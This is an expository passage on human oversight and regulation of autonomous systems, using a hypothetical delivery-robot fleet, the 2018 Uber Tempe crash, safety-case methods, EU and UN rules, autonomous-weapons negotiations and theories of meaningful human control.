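Managers also need a rule for stopping the fleet. Counting crossings in front of undetected vehicles would reveal a problem sooner than waiting for a collision. The fleet makes about 150,000 crossings a month. If it performs as the developers' model predicts, it should average 0.17 of these misses a month. If it made one crossing in ten in low sun without any help, it would average about 1.7 misses a month, but only about two collisions a year from missed vehicles.

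| Misses in a month that stop the fleet | Monthly chance of stopping a fleet that performs as predicted | Monthly chance of stopping a fleet with the low-sun problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 2 | 1.3 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 3 | 0.07 per cent | 25 per cent |

A manager who stops the fleet after one miss would interrupt a sound service about twice a year. Waiting for two misses in the same month would make such interruptions very rare, but a faulty fleet would run for about two months on average before the rule stopped it. A reasonable compromise is to close the street after the first miss and stop the whole fleet after the second. The company should set the rule before the service starts, because a manager with parcels to deliver will be tempted to treat each incident as an exception.

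### Attention, trust and takeover

Even in low sun, only about one in 9,400 of the crossings that the robots classify as clear has a vehicle approaching. Operators who reviewed all 500 such crossings a day would see a missed vehicle about once every 19 days, so they could easily get into the habit of approving everything.

Psychologists call this automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare, so a better detector could make the delivery operators less attentive and reduce the expected safety gain. The manager could measure their attention by adding recordings of crossings where a vehicle is known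 to be present to the queue. If the operators notice the vehicle in 270 of 300 recordings, the 90 per cent column of the table is about right.

More time does not guarantee a successful takeover. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the automation returned control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose while the aircraft was stalling, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correction seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

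The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they mainly monitored. Elish cites research showing that manual skills decline when automation takes over, and that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases. Delivery operators who only approve crossings may similarly struggle to steer a stalled robot out of the road. The company could have them practise on a closed course every month and include this time in its staffing plan.

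*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) argues that an interface gives people effective control only if they can use it to achieve their goals and have adequate training. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, and machine learning makes both problems worse. Displays that explain how the system reached its conclusion can help, but they also give operators more to interpret. Puscas adds that people who work with a system that keeps learning need further training to keep their expectations accurate. For example, after an update to the delivery robots' detector, operators might worry about the wrong crossings unless someone told them what had changed.

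### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was going about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the driver.

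| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay still |
| 1.5 | It changes the classification to "other" and plans to steer around her |
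| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered it.

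The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms. It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over, but the system did not alert them when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

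The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the systems so that both could run together.

In autumn 2017 Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber gave the remaining driver a tablet for this task. The driver then had more to do and nobody in the next seat to notice a lapse. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

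Uber had a camera facing the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. On the trip that ended in the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

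The table assigns the main decisions to roles and gives the evidence on whether a different decision would have helped.

| Decision | Role | Evidence on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Discard earlier positions and ignore crossings away from a crosswalk | Designer | In Uber's simulation, revised software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided it |
| Delay emergency braking and never use it only to soften an impact | Designer | The NTSB judged that refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk |
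| Switch off the Volvo's own braking | Developer | In Volvo's simulation, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others |
| Use one driver and seldom check the recordings | Manager | The NTSB judged that both decisions weakened supervision, but nobody tested the effect |
| Look away from the road | Operator | An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react |
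| Allow tests without reviewing the company's safety plan | Regulator | The NTSB considered Arizona's oversight insufficient |

The two companies ran their own simulations, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a test at Thatcham Research in Britain supports Volvo's result. On a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

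The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's inadequate oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. These findings do not assign legal blame.

Uber later returned to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure how much they improved drivers' attention.

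### Who was prosecuted

The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another Arizona county (Polk, March 2019). Polk concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (WAMC, 2019). Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, notes that Uber had long since settled with Herzberg's family. Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit the same year. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised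 probation.

The authorities said Vasquez was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, according to Billeaud and Snow, in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. If her lawyers were right, the way Uber organised the work may have contributed to her distraction. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

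### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, at the expense of the nearest operator. It can happen without anyone intending it.

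Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error in their early headlines, meaning errors by the operators and not by designers or managers.

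Rules can have the same effect. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does. Regulators consider an autopilot to work correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot appears to be the only part of the system that failed. Elish points out that no certificate covers how well pilot and autopilot work together.

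Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Journalists blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

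Elish discussed the Tempe crash before the NTSB's final report and Vasquez's guilty plea. Within days of the crash, the police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The later prosecution partly fits Elish's account. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so it was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked how she was coping, and the company faced no criminal charge. Several people had made decisions that contributed to the death, so this was not a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

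The delivery company's own referral system could create a moral crumple zone. Suppose an operator approves a crossing in low sun, and a van driver is badly hurt swerving to avoid the robot. The log shows the operator's name next to "approved", but it may not show that 40 other robots were waiting or that a manager had cut the evening shift to one person. The company should therefore store with each approval the picture the operator saw, the length of the queue, and the name of the manager who set the staffing level.

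## What regulators decide

Regulators can decide what a robot's makers must prove, where the robot may go and who must be able to stop it. Arizona let Uber test its self-driving cars without reviewing the company's safety plan. The NTSB considered this insufficient oversight. A stricter regulator could have examined the plan, required a second person in each car or refused permission.

### Instruments before and after release

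Authorities have six main instruments, which they often combine.

| Instrument | What the authority does | In the delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Binding requirement | Prescribes a feature or a result | Every robot must stop within 1 metre |
| Type approval | Approves one design, after which the maker must build every copy to match | A laboratory tests one robot on behalf of all 100 |
| Permit with conditions | Allows use within stated limits | 10 robots on 40 streets, in daylight |
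| Assurance case | Reviews the company's argument and evidence that the robot is safe enough | The company defends its figure of one collision per million crossings |
| Duty to report | Obliges the company to disclose certain events | The company reports every crossing in front of an undetected vehicle |
| Recall | Orders or oversees a repair | Every robot gets a corrected detector |

Whether a robot meets a binding requirement can depend on the test conditions the authority chooses. The delivery robot needs 0.98 metres to stop on dry pavement and 1.96 metres on wet leaves, so it would pass a test of the 1-metre rule on dry pavement and fail one on wet leaves.

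A small trial permit limits the harm an unsafe robot can do, but it produces little evidence. Ten robots together make 500 crossings a day, so they would need more than 16 years to complete the 3 million clean crossings that would confirm the target. The regulator therefore has to rely on other evidence before it lets the fleet grow.

Reports and recalls come after release, but they also influence design, because a company that expects to pay for a recall has a reason to test more beforehand. The United States relies heavily on reports and recalls to regulate cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards, as it did with Autopilot. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that federal transport guidance from 2018 no longer assumed a human driver, while some states still required one as a safety measure.

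### From claim to evidence

An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some required property. If the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous system. The University of York first issued this guidance in 2022 and revised it in July 2026.

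The argument starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers split this into two claims, one about the system inside its conditions of use and one about what happens outside them, for example if a robot strays onto the wrong street or a person takes over the steering. For the first, they argue that they have identified the hazardous scenarios and that the system deals with each one. They write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave given its surroundings and those hazards.

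They then turn this concept into safety requirements, first for the whole system and then for its parts. At each level they show directly that the design meets a requirement, pass the requirement down to a more detailed level, or do both. They also have to look for failures that the design itself introduces. In the delivery fleet, one branch of the argument could run like this:

1. On its approved streets, the fleet has at most one collision per million crossings.
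2. Missed vehicles cause at most 0.6 of these.
3. The robot crosses only after two "clear" reports, and waits if its light sensor detects glare.
4. A proof shows that the control software always demands two reports. Recordings show that the detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles, and a separate test shows that the light sensor detects glare 95 per cent of the time.

Hawkins and colleagues draw such arguments as diagrams and mark some of the links with black squares, which they call assurance claim points. At these points the developers must also explain why what they have written should be trusted. For example, they must explain why they believe their list of hazards is complete, because evidence that the robot handles every listed hazard is worth little if others are missing.

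### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer can start with the company's calculation that, with the light sensor fitted, missed vehicles lead to 0.17 collisions per million crossings, well below its limit of 0.6. This assumes that one in ten crossings in front of an undetected vehicle ends in a collision. If the developers got that figure by driving a dummy car at a robot 20 times, with 2 collisions, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 32 per cent. The reviewer also knows that the detector's miss rate on quiet streets comes from 300 recordings and could be as high as 2.89 per cent.

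| What the reviewer assumes instead | Collisions from missed vehicles per million crossings |
|---|---|
| Nothing different | 0.17 |
| 32 per cent of these crossings end in a collision | 0.54 |
| The light sensor detects only half of the glare | 0.67 |
| The detector misses 2.89 per cent of vehicles | 1.1 |
| 32 per cent end in a collision and the detector misses 2.89 per cent | 3.5 |

The company's case still holds if only the dummy-car trials are in doubt, but not if the detector is. The reviewer should therefore ask for more recordings before asking for more crash tests. The last row is pessimistic because both figures are unlikely to be at the top of their range at once, but the company still has to explain why it considers that combination too improbable to matter.

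The reviewer can also look for hazards that nobody listed. For example, two robots waiting side by side may block each other's view. Applying SACE would not necessarily reveal this hazard, because it covers the safety of an individual system and does not explicitly deal with groups of them. The reviewer can also check whether the evidence fits the claim. The proof may apply to last month's software, or the recordings may come from another town.

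A flawless safety case can still be based on the wrong target. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. They warn that defining it can be very hard for autonomous systems, because the tolerable level of risk may differ from that for an equivalent system without autonomy, and because the new risks have to be weighed against possible safety benefits. The regulator has to settle the definition before the safety case can establish anything useful. The top claim covers the robot's whole life, but the guidance covers only the work done before deployment, so someone also has to keep the case up to date afterward.

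### Reactions, rules and principles

Regulators also need to know which kind of evidence suits which part of the robot. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each in its own way.

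- The reactions layer handles immediate control, such as steering and braking. Regulators already know how to assess this, since autopilots and other control systems do similar work.
- The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law. Developers can write many of these in a formal language and use model checking or proof to show that the software follows them.
- The principles layer decides what to do when the rules do not cover a situation or conflict with something more important.

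The layers correspond to tasks that people have gradually handed over to machines. A person with a hammer controls the tool, knows the rule against hitting people with it and decides whether an emergency justifies breaking that rule. A self-driving car controls itself and follows the traffic rules. It enters the principles layer if it also decides to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

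The delivery robot's kerb brake belongs to the reactions layer, and the requirement for two "clear" reports belongs to the rules layer. Suppose a robot is waiting on a narrow pavement and a paramedic with a stretcher needs to get past. Rolling into the road without two "clear" reports would break a rule, but staying put could delay the patient. The company can leave this decision to an operator, and the robot then has almost no principles layer to certify. A regulator could reasonably require operators to make such decisions in a first permit, if they answer quickly.

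Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. A car may break the speed limit because its software has the wrong limit for that road, in which case the map needs correcting. But if the car speeds because it has calculated that this is the best way to avoid an accident, the question is whether the law should allow it. They note that German law at the time did not allow speeding even to save a life.

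The framework suits robots whose software keeps these functions separate. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements has no separate rules layer to inspect. Developers can provide part of that layer by adding a run-time monitor with explicit limits, but the regulator would then certify the monitor, and the network's behaviour within those limits would still need testing.

### European and British rules for civilian robots

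The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, covers the human role in the most detail. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

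If the delivery fleet fell under these rules, the robot's maker would be the provider and the delivery company would be the deployer. A button that stopped a robot in the middle of the road would probably not put it in a "safe state", so the maker would have to design the button to let a robot that was already crossing reach the other side before stopping. The delivery company would have to employ enough trained people to operate the button.

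Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no figure. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. A detector that misses 1 per cent of vehicles might be appropriate on a quiet street but not on a busy one, so the argument over the reliability target takes place in the provider's risk assessment.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 where the AI is part of a regulated product. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and most of its duties do not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval law.

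The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, deals more directly with how robots operate. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and autonomous mobile machines must have a function that lets a supervisor receive information and stop them remotely. An independent body must assess certain safety components that use machine learning. The regulation leaves the maker to define the task and movement space, and mostly leaves numerical reliability levels to technical standards.

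The United Nations rules on automated driving can be far more specific. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h. A driver must be available to take over, and if they do not respond, the car must stop on its own.

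The original version also specifies when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. If v is the difference in speed in metres a second, the duty applies when the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the result is 1.18 seconds, so the car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead. This requirement applies only if the other vehicle has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. The regulator has thus fixed part of the model of the world, including which collisions count as avoidable.

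Such formulas are harder to write for a town, where a vehicle may have to account for a child, a bus and a parked van at once. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation for automated driving systems in general. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management and monitoring after release.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A delivery fleet that was safer than the average courier but less safe than a careful one would fail that standard. The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and journeys without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of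 2027.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The United States Department of Defense regulates its own weapons through Directive 3000.09. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the 2012 version says designers must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply constant human input. The directive focuses on design and requires hardware and software verification and realistic tests. A weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with the operator's intentions should request further input or break off the attack. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, keeping the phrase about judgment and setting no numerical limit on errors.

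Internationally, states have discussed these weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works by consensus. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to ensure it:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
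- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

The draft also called for tests, training and legal reviews, with a new review when a modification significantly affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. It specified the human role and the kinds of limits on use, but left each state to set the actual limits.

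Much of the argument at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, was over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel preferred to put "control" first. It argued that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous supervision, whereas people might exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters and the decision to activate the weapon. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully.

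The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, and therefore to anticipate and limit them. But the ICRC insisted that the listed measures were a minimum and all compulsory, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. The disagreement matters because a commander who must limit area, duration and targets has less freedom than one who may choose among the three.

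The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the description depends on a weapon's capability, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. A maker therefore cannot avoid the description by calling an autonomous mode secondary.

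Sari warns that this could extend legal review to equipment that is not itself a weapon, simply because it could contribute to an attack. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. This makes it unclear to a designer where the system under review ends.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to adopt the draft but called for it to prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed the same ban and called for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time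 the weapon strikes.

The adopted text is not a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference in Geneva then ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others was enough to block a mandate, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

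The table compares what these rules fix.

| Rule | Model of the world | Conditions of use | Reliability target | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Left to the provider | Provider states the intended purpose | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares | Oversight by design, by the deployer or both |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Left to the maker | Maker defines the task and movement space | Mostly left to standards | Remote supervisor for autonomous mobile machines |
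| UN Regulation 157 | Partly fixed, as in the cut-in formula | Type of road and maximum speed | Pass or fail in stated situations | Driver takes over on request |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to the company | Set in each authorisation | At least as safe as careful, competent drivers | Names who is responsible |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Left to developers | Depends on the weapon and its approval | No number | "Appropriate" human judgment |
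| UN expert group's text | Left to states | Kinds of limits, without figures | Adequate predictability and reliability | Control and human judgment |

### Evidence from the maker

Most of these rules depend on evidence that the maker produces. Makers can leave out important evidence, as Boeing did when it did not report a pilot's ten-second reaction. A company can also mislead regulators by selectively reporting real results. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses 2 per cent of vehicles, and its developers test it on five separate sets of 300 recordings but submit only the best result. There is a 55 per cent chance that at least one set shows 3 misses or fewer, a miss rate of 1 per cent or less. If the safety case uses 1 per cent, the true collision risk in ordinary light is about four times the figure it gives.

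Most tests have to be left to the company, because nobody else knows the robot well enough and a regulator that repeated every test would need a second engineering department. The decisive tests are an exception. The regulator could require the company to register each test before running it and to submit every result. It could also test the detector on 300 recordings of its own that the developers never see. A detector with a 2 per cent miss rate has only a 15 per cent chance of missing 3 or fewer of them.

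The authority that reviews a weapon is often also its buyer. A SIPRI side-event note on the UNODA meeting page for the expert group describes procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews and assurance. A defence ministry can demand far more data from a supplier than a town council can from a delivery company. But the ministry also wants the weapon, and outsiders may never see the review.

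### Standards that industry helps to write

Regulators often rely on standards for the details. Fisher and colleagues explain that panels of experts usually write them, that most existing standards barely cover autonomy or uncertainty, and that engineers cannot yet simply convert written standards into formal specifications for a checking tool. Many of the experts who write standards work for the companies that will have to comply with them. A committee of robot makers might choose to measure collisions per mile, which would make a fleet that spends most of its time on the pavement look safer than it is.

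Companies reply that they have the expertise and that a standard nobody can meet protects no one. Both points are fair, but a public body can still put precise numbers into the rule itself, as with the collision formula in Regulation 157. A sensible division is for experts to decide how to measure a failure rate and for the public authority to decide which rate is acceptable. Dependence on standards can also delay the law. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards that companies were supposed to use were late.

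### Approval and software updates

Regulators approve a particular design, but the delivery company may update its robots' software every month. If a review takes three months, the robots run either old software or software that nobody outside the company has examined.

Delaying a safety update can lead to collisions that it would have prevented. Suppose an update adds the light-sensor check and cuts collisions from missed vehicles from 1.16 to 0.17 per million crossings. The fleet makes 450,000 crossings in three months, so a three-month delay would lead to about 0.45 additional collisions on average. But if a faulty update raised the rate to 20 per million, the full fleet would have about 3 collisions a month. Releasing the update to five robots first would reduce the expected number to 0.15 a month.

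Regulators can sort updates by risk. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a management system for software updates and to check whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but lets a provider include certain planned changes in the original assessment. For the delivery fleet, the regulator might approve in advance any retrained detector that passes a fixed test on the regulator's own recordings and then runs on five robots for a month. The company would have to apply again to change the light sensor's limit or add a district.

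This arrangement still relies on the company to classify its updates honestly, and a small change to a neural network can have large effects. Random inspections would help, as would a rule that the company must restore the previous version after a stated number of missed vehicles. Running an update on five robots for a month would catch only gross faults, since they make about 7,500 crossings in that time.

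## Whether control by design is meaningful human control

Suppose one of the delivery robots injures a cyclist while crossing a street. Nobody approved that particular crossing. A developer set the detector's sensitivity a year earlier, a manager added the street to the robots' map in spring, and the operator on duty was watching a different robot. The fleet is under meaningful human control only if at least one of these people had enough control to be rightly held responsible for what the robot did.

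### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that much of the recent literature builds on. It starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's (1998) theory of how people control their own actions, which holds that responsibility for an action requires "guidance control". Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action has to respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would usually change what the person does. Someone whose fear of open spaces keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help in the street fails this test, even if they know they ought to go. Second, the process has to be the person's own. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, so they are still responsible for the decision.

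Under this theory, people can be responsible even if all their actions have causes in their brains and circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore see no reason to think that handing a decision to a machine always destroys responsibility. They extend both parts of the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition. A system tracks human moral reasons if it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts relevant to them, were different. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer win a tennis final and concludes that he is this year's champion. The belief is true, but the broadcaster was showing last year's final during a rain break. The viewer doesn't know that Federer has won this year, because they would have believed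 it even if he had lost.

A machine can be right by accident in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs, and so failed when shown a husky in the snow. A delivery robot's detector that had learned to recognise cars by their headlights would pass every test at dusk but miss a car with its lights off.

The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track, as long as they are human. A system can sometimes act against its operator's wishes and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or other people involved. For example, a delivery robot that follows a rule against crossing in glare, even when its operator is in a hurry, is tracking the reasons of whoever imposed the rule.

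Systems that work with probabilities can also be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the relevant features of the world. Reliability is then part of the definition of control, but this threshold is different from a collision target. On a street where a vehicle is coming only one time in 100,000, a robot with no detector would have one collision per million crossings, so it would meet the company's target without responding to vehicles.

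The requirement that the process be one's own becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. For a machine, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account as designed for systems that involve many people, only some of whom need to meet the conditions.

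Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as a deliberate crime committed under meaningful human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, under which a system must track the reasons that justify an action, not just those that motivate the person in charge. The commander's weapon would probably fail that test. The stricter reading fits ordinary moral language better, but it makes it harder to say that the commander was in control and is therefore guilty.

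### Representations, authority and records

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. One is the moral operational design domain, described earlier. Another is that people and software have compatible representations of the task, each other's limits and who is in charge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a car whose driver believes the automation is in control while the automation treats the driver as in control. In the delivery fleet, an operator might see "waiting" on the screen and assume that the robot needs approval, when it will cross after its next "clear" report.

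A third property is that the responsibility of anyone who may be blamed should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Suppose one operator has a stop button for all 100 robots, which work 10 hours a day and together spend about 7 hours a day in the road. If crossings are spread evenly over the day, then while the operator is watching one robot cross, at least one other is in the road about half the time. The operator has authority over every crossing but is able to watch only some of them, so the company should not make the operator responsible for all of them.

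The last property is an explicit link between the machine's actions and people's decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and after any outcome it should be easy to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want a link that others can inspect. For example, after a collision in low sun, the company's records should show the light sensor's limit, who set it and which tests they relied on.

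Researchers have also begun to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they feel they have in partially automated cars with data on their behaviour. The delivery company could compare how much control its operators feel with how often they hold back a robot in time.

### The case for control by design

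The argument that design decisions can give people meaningful control has three premises:

1. Design decisions bound what the robot does.
2. Identifiable people make those decisions knowingly.
3. Bounding a robot's behaviour in this way is control.

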